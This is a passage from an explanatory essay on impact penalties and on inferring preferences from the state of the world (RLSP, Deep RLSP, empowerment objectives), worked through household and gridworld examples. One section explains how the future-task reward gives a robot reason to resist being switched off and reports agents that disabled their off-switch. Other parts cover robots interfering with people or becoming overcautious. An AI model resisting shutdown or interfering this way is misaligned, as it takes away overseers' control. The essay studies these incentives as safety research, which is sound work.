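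The commenter then asked about an agent that only warns people. If people would stop the disaster only if warned, the warning has as much impact as stopping it. An AUP agent would therefore be allowed to warn of a disaster only if it was also allowed to cause one. This follows from the pipe calculation, because the penalty is 0.81 both for saving a goal worth 0.81 and for destroying one that would otherwise have survived.

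Turner disagreed, for three reasons. He expected AUP agents to prevent disasters that would not disable the agent itself. He also thought the agent would avoid causing a disaster because people would switch it off for doing so, and AUP penalises actions that change the chance of being switched off. Finally, an agent whose goal is to save people gains nothing by putting them in danger. He acknowledged the complication that people would have to leave the agent on when it failed to prevent a disaster but switch it off if it caused one.

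The commenter replied that if people have any control over the agent, their survival affects what the agent can do, so saving them has a high impact by AUP's measure. Turner accepted this and said he had been thinking of a local disaster far away. The commenter had in mind something like an earthquake on the San Andreas fault that disrupted the engineers in San Francisco who supervised the agent. The commenter also argued that the risk of being switched off would deter the agent only from disasters that people could trace to it, and that designers add an impact penalty because the agent's goal may reward extreme behaviour they did not foresee.

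The commenter's case seems stronger for Alice's kitchen. The robot works there, so the flood changes the robot's options and is not remote in Turner's sense. His point about an agent whose goal is to save people is sound, but the task reward then distinguishes rescuing from harming, and someone had to write that reward.

They also disagreed about whether the distinction requires human values. The commenter thought it could come from a simple urge to keep the world roughly as it was, which favours preventing a disaster over causing one. Turner replied that a world kept as it was could never change, and that deciding which changes to allow leads back to the full problem of human values. The builders in Alice's kitchen illustrate his point.

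### The toy train's last battery

Shah and colleagues tested something close to a rescue in their batteries experiment. They removed the vases and carpets from the toy-train room and made the train unbreakable. The train stopped after ten steps unless the robot put in a battery, and the supply of batteries was not replenished. The room had two batteries when Alice started. When the robot arrived, one was left and the train was still running.

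In this room, people want the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door. The specified reward covers both goals in the easy variant but only the door in the hard one, so there the robot has to infer that it should prevent the train from stopping.

| | Specified reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy variant | succeeds | only with a small penalty weight | only with a small penalty weight | succeeds |
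| Hard variant | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

In the hard variant, the robot with only the specified reward went to the door and let the train run down. Both penalties discouraged it from taking the battery. In the earlier calculation, relative reachability did not penalize saving a single goal, but this rescue also uses up an irreplaceable battery, so the penalty makes it score worse than doing nothing.

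RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice had probably put the battery in the train. Its robot picked up the remaining battery and stayed at the purple door except when delivering the battery to the train.

RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she did not want batteries, because the two preferences explain the state of the room almost equally well. The second preference would also give a robot a reason to use up a battery. The experiment therefore shows that RLSP produced the right rescue, but not that it fully identified why the rescue was right.

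The researchers repeated the test without giving RLSP the room's starting state, so every starting state was equally likely. Some possible pasts now began with a battery already gone, which slightly weakened the inferred dislike of batteries. In others, the train began with very little charge and Alice let it stop before giving it a battery, so RLSP gave a very small positive weight to the train losing charge. RLSP still delivered the battery in both variants.

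A wrong assumption about how long Alice had been in the room hurt the robot's performance more. If RLSP assumes that she acted for 100 steps, the only past that fits the room is one in which she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. No plausible preference explains that delay well, so the robot performs worse. It also performs worse with the apples, since someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. With the vases, though, a longer assumed period strengthens the evidence that she wanted them intact.

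The comparison predates the future-task reward, so there is no result for the basic version of that reward in this room. The explanation for the 98th step implies that a new battery can restart a stopped train. If so, a robot that values keeping its options open has a reason to let the train stop and save the battery, because it could still complete tasks that need the battery and tasks that need a running train.

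### When the absence of a disaster is evidence

The battery experiment works because the train would have stopped by now if nobody had done anything. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether Alice cares about some bad outcome, and finds that the outcome has not happened. Let *q* be the probability that it would happen in any one period without effort on her part, and let *T* be the number of periods she has been there. If she doesn't care, the outcome is still absent with probability $(1-q)^T$. If she does care, that probability is at most 1. The odds that she cares are therefore at most

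$$\frac{P(\text{cares} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{does not care} \mid \text{absent})} \le \frac{1}{(1-q)^T}$$

These odds are high only if $(1-q)^T$ is small, meaning that the outcome would probably have happened while people were acting if nobody had prevented it. Its absence then shows that somebody made an effort. A train that started fully charged and has run for five steps is no evidence of effort, because it would be running anyway. After twelve steps, it can only be running because someone gave it a battery.

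Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice wants a given disaster prevented. If a tray under the fridge has a 5% chance of overflowing on any day when nobody empties it, and it has not overflowed in 100 days, the probability that she wants it emptied can be as high as 99.4%. Now suppose a pipe bursts about once in 50 years and Alice has lived in the house for five. Even if she didn't mind floods, the kitchen would have about a 90% chance of being dry, so a dry kitchen raises the probability that she minds them to 53% at most. If a disaster could not have happened before the robot arrived, its absence is no evidence of what she wants, and the probability stays at 50%.

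A rare or unprecedented disaster therefore leaves no trace in the state of the house, although those are often the disasters that people most want a robot to prevent. The condition also requires that Alice could have made a difference. (The oxygen in the air fails this test, since human effort did not put it there.)

RLSP might still learn enough to close the valve in two ways. First, Alice may have prepared for a flood by fitting the valve or wrapping the pipes, and a robot with a good model of the world could treat those as effort. Second, RLSP learns a weight for each feature of a state, whatever caused it. If one feature is the amount of water on the floor and Alice mops up every spill, RLSP would learn a negative weight for that feature. A burst pipe puts far more water on the floor than any past spill, and because the reward is a weighted sum, the robot would treat 500 litres as 500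 times as bad as one. This second way would not work for a gas leak unless the designer's list included some feature that a gas leak shares with a nuisance Alice already deals with.

The robot can use the same reasoning to conclude that it should leave the sushi alone. Suppose the diner has had ten chances to take a dish and has ten empty plates on the table. A diner with no interest in sushi who took each dish with probability 0.5 would leave ten empty plates about once in a thousand evenings. A diner who wanted it and took each dish with probability 0.95 would do so on about 60% of evenings. The robot can therefore be almost certain that the next dish should arrive, but it has no such evidence before the first dish reaches the table.

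State inference can thus distinguish a welcome rescue from meddling, which the formulas based only on options cannot. But the batteries experiment tests only the rescue. It does not include a person about to use something up for their own benefit, so it does not show that a robot running RLSP would both deliver the battery and let someone eat without interfering.

### Putting the vase back on the belt

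The initial inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo a rescue, even when the rescue is its task. For example, a robot might lift a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, because in the world used for comparison nobody lifted the vase, so it is broken for the rest of the episode.

With the same two goals as in the kitchen calculation, under relative reachability the agent loses 0.19β at every step while the vase is intact, and under a symmetric penalty it loses 1.00β, where β is the penalty weight. These penalties stop only if the vase breaks. The repaired future-task reward creates the same incentive to break the vase as relative reachability.

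Turner's stepwise baseline avoids this. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, penalties are sums of absolute values and so are never negative, which means no later action can cancel an earlier penalty. One of the post's gridworlds rewards the agent for saving an object from a conveyor belt and tests whether it then puts the object back. The AUP agent does not put it back. However, a robot with the same baseline leaves Alice's front door open.

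Krakovna and colleagues prefer the continuing, or state-based, reward, which gives the agent 1 at every step at which the vase is intact. In the example, keeping the vase is then worthwhile under relative reachability if 0.19β is less than 1, so β must be below about 5.3. Under the symmetric penalty, β must be below 1. The agent can still go back and shut the front door, because it gets no task reward for leaving the door open. Krakovna and colleagues think it is reasonable to rely on the task reward to specify which effects belong to the task, since those effects are part of what the agent should do, and designers can specify that more easily than everything it should leave alone.

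Lindner and colleagues see two problems with this solution besides the incentive to resist being switched off. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the harmful side effects of keeping the task done. And many tasks, such as keeping a house clean, have no single state that marks completion. They suggest a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase surviving, but could undo other changes, such as the open door. This requires a causal graph of the environment and, so far, a task with a clear goal state.

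A state-based reward also protects a rescue only if the designer thought to request it. If the robot closes Alice's valve while its task is to reach the purple door, the task reward doesn't cover the kitchen, and a penalty based on the initial baseline could give the robot a reason to open the valve again. RLSP could supply the missing reward. The reward it infers depends on the features of each state, so if it included a preference for dry floors, the robot would be rewarded for a dry kitchen at every step.

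### Future tasks weighted by preferences

These results suggest combining the two proposals. One could use the state of the house to estimate which states Alice is likely to want, and weight future tasks accordingly, rather than making them all equally likely as Krakovna and colleagues did.

Suppose the robot infers a weight of 0.9 for a dry kitchen and 0.1 for a flooded one. For the sushi, it infers 0.9 for an eaten dish and 0.1 for an uneaten one. The distances are the same as before. The total values of the future tasks are then:

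| | Robot intervenes | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe, basic reward | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, basic reward | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Pipe, with reference agent | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, with reference agent | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Under the basic reward, the robot closes the valve and leaves the dish alone. With the reference agent, it leaves both alone, because a goal that the default makes unreachable earns no reward, whatever its weight. A designer who wants unrequested rescues with this method therefore has to drop the reference agent, which leaves only the weights to stop the robot from taking people's food.

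The weights would have to be very accurate. In this example, the robot leaves the dish on the belt only if the weight on an eaten dish is above 0.81. With γ = 0.99, the weight would have to be above 0.98, because a more patient robot loses less by keeping its options open. At that γ, a robot that is 95% sure the diner wants the sushi would still take it away.

The combination also behaves differently from RLSP when the state of the house contains no evidence about an event. RLSP alone then has no reason to act. With equal weights, the basic future-task reward favours stopping anything irreversible, so the robot would close the valve even if no pipe had ever burst before, and it would also stop the builders on their first day. The combination therefore responds to rare disasters that RLSP alone would miss, but it also makes the robot interfere with welcome events it has not seen before.

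Krakovna and colleagues mention learning the task distribution from human feedback as future work. They also suggest that starting from a reward for avoiding side effects could reduce the feedback needed to learn people's preferences. They did not test either idea, and Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability but did not combine them. The closest experiments are in *Be Considerate*, but there the researchers supplied the guesses about other people's goals by hand. No one seems to have published a test that weights future tasks by preferences inferred from the state of the world.

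A simpler option would be to use the existing formulas to decide when to ask someone. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. With the symmetric penalty of 0.81, the robot would ask before acting in both places. Alice would tell it to close the valve, and the diner would tell it to leave the dish. But Alice is out, and the robot would need an answer before the water spread or the dish went past.

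## New errors that the two methods introduce

When Alice is out and the water is rising, the robot can't ask her anything, so it has to act on the preferences it has inferred or the future tasks it has counted, and either can be wrong. A robot that measures its impact against inaction avoids many of these mistakes because its penalty doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

### Things Alice never came near

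RLSP learns from the accidents that Alice avoided, so it learns nothing about accidents she had no chance to cause. Shah and colleagues show this with a room in which Alice walks to the black door. The vase is nowhere near her shortest path, but it stands on the robot's path to the purple door. RLSP infers a weight close to zero for broken vases, so its robot walks through the vase. Robots under the starting-state penalty and relative reachability go around it, because neither penalty depends on where Alice walked.

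In that test, RLSP was given Alice's starting position. When it instead treated every starting position as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. Alice might then have started at the purple door, and the shortest path from there to the black door goes through the vase, so the unbroken vase is some evidence that she took care to avoid it.

The constructed example with the direct route and the detour shows how much evidence this adds. Suppose one starting point in ten puts the vase in Alice's way, and from the other nine it survives whatever she wants. The vase is then intact with probability

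$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.27 \approx 0.93$$

if she is indifferent, and

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.88 \approx 0.99$$

if she cares. A robot that began with even odds is now 52% sure that she cares. It would be at 50% if it knew she had started far from the vase, and at 77% if it knew the vase had been in her way. After fifty trips from random starting points, it would reach 96%.

Uncertainty about the starting point therefore protects the vase Alice never approached, but it weakens the evidence about one she had to walk around. Both effects appeared in the experiments:

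| | Known starting point | Every starting point equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Vase room | negative weight on broken vases, small positive weight on carpets | weaker negative weight on vases, almost none on carpets |
| Toy train | negative weight on broken trains | slightly stronger negative weight |
| Apples | positive weight on apples in the basket | smaller positive weight, robot still harvests |
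| Far-away vase | almost no weight, robot breaks the vase | robot avoids the vase |

The apples matter less in the second column because the basket may already have held one or two when Alice began. The train matters more, perhaps because she had more opportunity to step on it from some starting points.

This remedy covers only things that Alice could have reached from somewhere. Shah's extreme example is quasars, which nobody can affect, so their state contains no information about anyone's wishes. The wiring behind Alice's walls poses a similar problem if the robot can reach it and she cannot.

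### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

People also need things they did nothing to bring about. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it there. RLSP assumes that people have changed the world to suit their preferences, but people need oxygen because they evolved in an atmosphere that already contained it. Daniel Filan raised this problem when the Berkeley group first discussed the idea.

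Carbon dioxide is a harder case because people have added it to the air, so RLSP might infer, as Shah points out, that they want more of it. The algorithm might not be able to tell whether people like warm houses or the carbon dioxide that boilers emit, just as it could not tell a preference for running trains from a dislike of batteries in the batteries room. If warmth and emissions always rise together and the prior is the same for both, RLSP gives them equal weights. A robot with those weights would choose a gas boiler over a heat pump that kept the house just as warm.

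Shah and colleagues think the missing preference for oxygen matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems. An impact penalty doesn't need evidence that anybody put the oxygen there on purpose. It can discourage an agent from removing the oxygen as long as the penalty's description of the world includes the composition of the air.

### Misreading how the house got that way

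A robot with a wrong model of the world can credit Alice with changes that happened by themselves. In an example from Shah, a robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles. It finds a dusty vase and concludes that Alice wanted it dusty.

Suppose the robot thinks that a person who likes dust would put it on a vase 90% of the time, and an indifferent person 1% of the time. Starting from even odds, it becomes 99% sure that Alice likes dust, which is false, and it may start dirtying her clean vases. A correct model would predict a dusty vase under both hypotheses, so the odds would stay even. This error is worse than the one in the earlier example, where the robot believed that vases survive collisions and so learned nothing.

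The robot can infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges when Alice's plans end, even if it has a perfect model of dust and vases. RLSP assumes that her episode ends when the robot arrives, so it cannot treat anything in the house as preparation for something later. If the robot arrives the day before she moves out and finds the living room full of packed boxes, it may infer that she likes having them there.

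Suppose the effort of packing gives Alice a reward of −20, and she places no value on the boxes themselves. If her episode ends tonight, the probability that she packs is about two in a billion under the model, so RLSP can explain the packed boxes only by giving them a large positive weight. If the episode ran until tomorrow and the move gave her a reward of 50, she would almost certainly pack even if the boxes had a weight of zero.

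Shah admits that the group had no good reason to end Alice's plans at that moment. They copied the assumption from maximum causal entropy, where it is more reasonable because the program receives whole demonstrations. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly finished, and did not redo it because the algorithm was performing well enough. A version in which Alice keeps planning would be better, but the robot would still have to include the move among its possible explanations.

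Inferring preferences from the state of the world can also go wrong when that state results from neglect. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the later version of RLSP, describes Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess makes it hard to infer how clean he would like the room to be.

Suppose a tidy room is worth 2 to Bob and meeting a deadline is worth 5, and he has time for only one. A robot whose model omits the deadline gives him a 0.12 probability of leaving a mess if he values tidiness at 2, and 0.5 if he is indifferent. When it observes the mess, it lowers the probability that he cares about tidiness from 50% to 19%. A robot whose model includes the deadline predicts a mess either way, so its estimate only drops to 49%. The second robot avoids the error but still hasn't learned that Bob would like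 a clean room. The researchers therefore treat the state of the world as a way to reduce human supervision, not replace it entirely.

### Several people, and people who change their minds

RLSP models one person, but several people shape the state of most houses. Suppose Alice likes the heating at 17 degrees and Bob likes it at 23, and they settle on 20. A robot that assumes a single occupant infers that this person likes 20 degrees. If Bob moves out, the robot will keep the house at 20, even though Alice prefers 17.

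People also restrict what others can do. A bicycle may stand in the hall because the landlord has banned bicycles from the courtyard, and a robot that does not know about the ban will infer that the bicycle's owner likes it there. Lindner, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone as one agent leaves out such constraints, and they expect houses like this to require new algorithms.

A person's preferences can also change over time. RLSP assumes they are fixed, whereas Stuart Armstrong describes human values as underdefined, changeable and manipulable. A cot may stay in the spare room for years after the child has outgrown it because nobody has taken it to the attic. Looking further into the past gives the robot more evidence, but some of it reflects preferences Alice no longer has.

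*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) criticizes methods that learn rewards from people more broadly. These methods usually assume that people have full information and make only random mistakes, so the rewards they learn mix a person's preferences with biases, beliefs and passing states such as hunger. If Alice keeps her windows shut because of a mistaken belief about pollen, RLSP may infer that she likes stale air. A robot using that inferred reward would keep them shut even after she learned the truth, unless something in the house changed.

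### When the inferred reward competes with the task

RLSP adds the inferred reward to Alice's instruction, which it weights by λ. But a single λ may not suit every task.

In the constructed example, evidence from one trip gave broken vases a weight of −0.60. The short path to the purple door is worth 0.08 more than the detour, so the robot spares the vase only if 0.08λ is less than 0.60, or λ is below 7.5. Suppose Alice has also mown her lawn every week for years, and RLSP has inferred a weight of 8 for keeping it. She asks the robot to dig up the lawn and plant vegetables, with a reward of 1. If each reward is counted once, the robot obeys only if λ is above 8. No value of λ makes the robot both spare the vase and dig up the lawn.

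The inferred reward can also make the robot do tasks that Alice didn't ask for, though she might welcome them on another day. Suppose she asks the robot to go to the purple door, where its episode ends, and it passes a tree on the way. RLSP has inferred that each apple in the basket is worth 0.5. Picking one delays the robot by two steps, which reduces its reward by 0.08λ. The robot will therefore stop to pick apples unless λ is above about 6.

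### How long Alice had been acting

RLSP must also be given the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of getting this number wrong. They made every starting point equally likely in this test because, with a known starting point and the wrong number of steps, RLSP often detected that the starting point was incompatible with the observed room.

When the assumed period was too short, the robot performed worse because Alice's reward remained uncertain. A person who has taken only one or two actions could be pursuing almost any goal. When the period was too long, the robot still learned what to leave alone but became worse at learning what to do.

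The effect can be large. Suppose Alice decides at every step whether to pick an apple. If she picked two in ten steps, the Boltzmann formula implies that picking is worth 1.4 less to her than her alternative. If she picked two in 100 steps, the difference is 3.9, so RLSP has much weaker evidence that she wants apples.

Assuming too long a period can also make the robot overcautious. If Alice doesn't care about her vase and it survived a single trip by luck, a robot that assumes she made five trips will be more than 99% sure that she does care.

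In most of these rooms, when the robot assumed the wrong period, its performance declined gradually towards what it would have achieved with the specified reward alone. The researchers concluded that RLSP did not make matters worse, but cautioned that this might be specific to their gridworlds. Real people make long plans with many parts, so a robot that assumes too short a past may consider only part of a plan and infer a bad reward.

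The later algorithm is less sensitive to this number. It simulates the past backwards from the observed state and no longer relies on a known distribution of starting states. But Lindner, Shah and colleagues note that information about the starting state may be crucial in some settings. Without it, the algorithm could infer that the world was already in its present state and Alice did nothing. This did not happen in their experiments, and they proposed a way to add information about the earlier state if it did.

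### Mistaking the robot's work for Alice's

RLSP runs once, when the robot arrives. If it repeated the inference on later states of the house, it could count the robot's own changes as evidence of what Alice wants, because its formula attributes every purposeful change to her. Shah and colleagues hoped for a version that revises its estimate while acting, but they do not discuss this case, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

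Suppose the robot is 52% sure that Alice wants the shoes by the door lined up, so it lines them up. It looks at the hall again that night. If it assumes that Alice arranged the shoes, and that each tidy row is as informative as the intact vase in the constructed example, its confidence rises to 78%. After three such nights it reaches 97%, although Alice has not touched the shoes.

The robot could avoid this by keeping a record of its actions and including them in the simulated past. It would then sum over only the possible actions of Alice that are consistent with that record. Her leaving the shoes in a row would still be evidence, but only weak evidence, since she might not have noticed them or might have been as busy as Bob. A new robot that replaced the old one without receiving its records would have the same problem.

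A helpful robot may also remove evidence of Alice's preferences. If it catches every vase she knocks over, intact vases no longer show that she is careful. The state of the house she arranged before the robot came may therefore be more informative than any later state, even though it becomes more outdated every year.

### Which future tasks count

The future-task reward doesn't depend on Alice's past, so it avoids all these misreadings. Its errors come from the choice of tasks to count. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state as an equally likely goal, which gives some objects far more weight than others.

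Suppose a room contains a vase, which can be whole or broken, and a jar of ten sweets. The robot can break the vase or throw away sweets, but cannot repair or replace either. The vase has two possible conditions and the jar has eleven, from empty to full, so there are 22 combinations. Leaving distances aside, here is what the robot can still reach after each loss:

| | Goals still reachable | Share of goals lost |
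|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 22 | 0% |
| Vase broken | 11 | 50% |
| One sweet thrown away | 20 | 9% |
| All sweets thrown away | 2 | 91% |

The robot would break the vase to save the sweets. If the room also contained a cat, killing it would lower the robot's reward exactly as much as breaking the vase. The designer could correct this by assigning a higher probability to goals that include a living cat, but that would mean putting human preferences into the reward by hand.

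The approximate agents in the 2020 experiments counted only goals from a store of 100 visited states. Each time an agent encountered a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing one in it. In a large house, the store could easily contain no goal that requires the contents of a particular cupboard. The robot would then have little reason to protect those contents, except where its neural network happened to generalise from other goals.

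### Chance events

The reference agent removes the reason to interfere only if the world is deterministic. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, for example, the vase may break in the agent's world but not in the reference agent's, or the reverse, because the algorithm simulates the reference agent separately.

Consider one future task that needs the vase whole, and ignore the distance to it. The task counts only if the vase survives in both the real world and the simulated one. If the robot does nothing, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the robot keeps the visitor away from the vase, the vase is certain to survive in the real world and survives with probability 0.9 in the simulated one. The robot therefore gains 0.09 by interfering.

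For an event with probability *p*, the gain is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

It is zero for events that are certain or impossible and highest, at 0.25, for events as unpredictable as a coin toss. A robot with this reward would have the strongest reason to control people when it could least predict what they would do.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the two agents under the same chance events, which is possible in a simulation by giving both worlds the same random seed. The visitor then breaks the vase in both worlds or in neither. The task is worth 0.9 on average whether or not the robot interferes, so the incentive to interfere disappears. But nobody can rerun real events with the same accidents and a different robot, and the researchers say it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulation.

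Real agents would also have to learn what happens when they do nothing. In the experiments, the agents estimated this from experience, and assumed that a state would stay the same if they had never tried doing nothing in it. This worked about as well as an exact baseline in these small rooms. But in a busy restaurant, an agent that had never waited beside the belt would assume that the sushi stays where it is, and could then mistake an ordinary delivery for the loss of an option.

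### Harm beyond the robot's reach

The future-task reward has trouble with vases that are far from the robot, whereas RLSP had trouble with the far-away vase because it was far from Alice. With γ = 0.95, a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.36 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.006. The robot therefore loses almost no reward by destroying a vase 100 steps away, even if it could have reached and used it.

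This matters because a robot can damage things far away from it. It could open a valve that floods the neighbour's cellar, or send a message that cancels someone's order in another city. If the robot could never have entered the cellar or used the order, the extra reward does not fall at all. A discount factor closer to 1 protects more distant objects, since a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37 when γ is 0.99. But it also gives the basic version a stronger reason to stop people from using things up, and it does not protect places the robot cannot reach.

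### Resisting the off switch

A robot that is off cannot carry out future tasks, so the basic reward gives it a reason to stay on. In the example room from the discussion of future tasks, the average value of the goals was 0.775 while the vase was whole. If Alice switches the robot off for good, the average falls to almost zero. With a weight β of 0.24, which is just high enough to make the robot go around the vase, staying on is worth about 0.19, more than twice the reward it loses by taking the detour.

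A temporary shutdown isn't much better. If the robot is off for 100 steps, each goal is worth only 0.6% of what it was, because the robot has to wait before it can start on it.

The reference agent helps in one case. If Alice would have switched off an idle robot at the same moment, the reference agent is off too, and the robot earns no extra reward by staying on. But it loses no reward by staying on either, so its ordinary task may be reason enough to resist shutdown. In the 2018 experiments, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switch for this reason.

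Suppose Alice reaches for the switch because the robot is about to ruin her garden. She would have had no reason to switch off a robot that did nothing, so the reference agent is still on. If the real robot is switched off, it can't do any of the tasks that the reference agent could do, whereas resisting preserves its ability to do at least some of them. The reference agent therefore fails to remove the incentive to resist in the case where Alice most needs the switch. This doesn't contradict the proof that no policy can beat inaction when there is no task, because a robot with no task would have stayed out of the garden.

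Krakovna and colleagues did not test shutdown in the 2020 paper. They list the search for undesirable incentives other than interference as future work.

### Counting other people's options

Some of these problems arise because the robot counts only its own options. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues base the extra reward on how well others can do after the robot has finished. This could protect the neighbour's cellar, and switching the robot off would by itself reduce the reward only if other people needed the robot.

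Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, give the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. It should leave some milk for the others and keep allergens out of their food. A version of the reward that depends on options adds

$$\alpha_2 \sum_{\mathcal{I}} P(\mathcal{I})\, \mathbb{1}[s \in \mathcal{I}]$$

when the robot finishes in state *s*, leaving out a discount factor. Each $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which somebody could start a particular activity, such as making porridge, and $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that this is the activity someone will attempt next. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the activity can start in *s* and 0 if it cannot. With four equally likely activities and $\alpha_2 = 2$, the robot would give up as much as 0.5 of its own reward to leave enough milk for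 the porridge.

Activities that use something up remain a problem. A diner can start eating a dish only while it is uneaten, so this robot might gain by delaying the meal until its own task is finished. A reward based on the diner's wellbeing would avoid that, but it requires knowing what the diner wants.

The reward can also give the robot a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the robot loses some reward at every step, there is no discounting, and at least one policy always finishes, because the robot would lose an infinite amount by carrying on forever. This guarantee no longer holds with discounting. If the robot loses 1 point per step and γ is 0.95, it loses only 20 points in total by carrying on forever. A robot that expects to lose 30 points for the state in which it leaves the kitchen would therefore do better to keep cooking.

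Their version that gives no credit for improvements has another problem, which is that harm and help to the same person can cancel out. Suppose the robot breaks Alice's vase, which lowers her expected total by 5, and then cleans her oven, which raises it by 5. Her total hasn't changed, so the robot gets no penalty for the vase. Different people's totals are also hard to compare. If a spoiled dinner is −2 on one student's scale and −200 on another's, the robot will mostly serve the second student unless somebody rescales the numbers. The researchers hope to estimate what people value by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and they warn that a wrong estimate could produce a policy that only seems to support people's wellbeing. If the robot estimated these values from the state of the kitchen, it could make all the mistakes that RLSP makes about Alice's house.

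Preserving one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. For example, someone with four equally likely actions that lead to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment. If an obstacle makes all four actions lead to the same place, they have 0 bits.

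Their gridworlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Even on the same layouts, the rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The bystanders followed fixed policies, whereas real people would probably adapt.

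Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of harm. If an assistant takes the only key to a room but always opens the door when the bystander needs to enter, the room is still reachable, but the bystander no longer decides when to go in. Empowerment misses a different kind of change, as Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out earlier. It measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, not which ones, so an agent could replace one option with another without changing the score.

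*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* counts goals instead, and gives more weight to people who have few. It measures the power of person *h* as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h(g)$ is the discounted probability that the person attains goal *g*, and ζ, which is greater than 1, favours goals that the person can attain reliably. It then combines everyone's power into

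$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where ξ is a positive number. Suppose ξ is 1 and every goal is either certain or impossible. If Alice can attain 2 goals and Bob 32, *P* is 0.91. If each can attain 8, *P* is 2, so the AI prefers the equal arrangement even though it offers fewer goals in total.

This AI does not try to infer what Alice currently wants, so the old cot in the spare room would not mislead it. It does need a model of how people would act for each goal they might have. The paper argues that such an AI would accept correction and follow orders, but would also protect itself from harm and disempowerment. These incentives can conflict when Alice wants to switch it off. Switching it off is one of her options, but she may be able to attain fewer of her other goals without its help.

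## Evidence from larger environments and current AI agents

In the small rooms of the earlier experiments, an algorithm can list every state and a researcher can write down every relevant feature, but neither is possible in a real house. Researchers have barely tried to scale up the future-task reward. When a neural network estimated the value of future tasks, the agents still ruined about one box per episode in the hardest room. Researchers have scaled state inference further, first to simulated robots with joints and momentum and later, in looser forms, to household robots and software assistants.

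### Simulating the past with neural networks

Deep RLSP is a 2021 algorithm from Lindner, Shah and colleagues. Like RLSP, it tries to infer what a person must have done to leave the world in its present state. It samples a few hundred possible pasts by simulating backwards in time, whereas RLSP sums over all of them.

It does this with two neural networks. One guesses the person's last action from the state that followed it. The other guesses the previous state from that action and its result. Starting from the observed state $s_0$, the algorithm alternates between them until it has a past of *T* steps. It then starts from the earliest state in that past and simulates forwards what the person would do if the current guess about their reward were correct. The reward weights θ change in proportion to the difference:

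$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s'_t)\Big]$$

Here φ(*s*) is the list of features of state *s*. Suppose Alice's vase is whole, but the current guess is that she likes broken vases. The vase is whole throughout every simulated past, because a broken vase cannot mend itself. In the forward simulations, Alice breaks it early, and it stays broken for, say, eight steps. The gradient for broken vases is then 0 − 8, which lowers their weight. The weights stop changing when the backward and forward simulations contain the same features.

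RLSP needed a hand-written list of features, but Deep RLSP learns them with a variational autoencoder. This network turns each state into a list of numbers (30 in these experiments) and learns to reconstruct the state from them. The researchers considered using a neural network that learns its own features as the reward, but rejected this because a single state contains too little information. Such a network would probably learn to give a reward of 1 to the exact state it had observed and 0 to everything else, a strange preference that RLSP's feature list rules out.

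The algorithm begins with pasts of one step and gradually extends them to ten. Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results, probably because small errors in the backward simulation accumulate. Deep RLSP doesn't need hand-picked features, but it still needs an accurate simulator. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model of the world, the resulting behaviour worked in the model but not in the real environment.

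### Pendulums, cheetahs and hoppers

The researchers tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward and took one or more states from that policy's behaviour. Deep RLSP received only these states and had to reproduce the behaviour. Each state includes the speed of each joint, which a photograph would not show.

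They compared it with a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which ignores the past and rewards the agent for states whose features resemble those of the observed state. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the original. GAIL had more information, because it also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed.

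The table gives average scores from a single state over three training runs, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Policy being copied | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13236 | 4591 (2073) | 6466 (3343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13361 | 5730 (2733) | 12443 (645) | −335 (46) |
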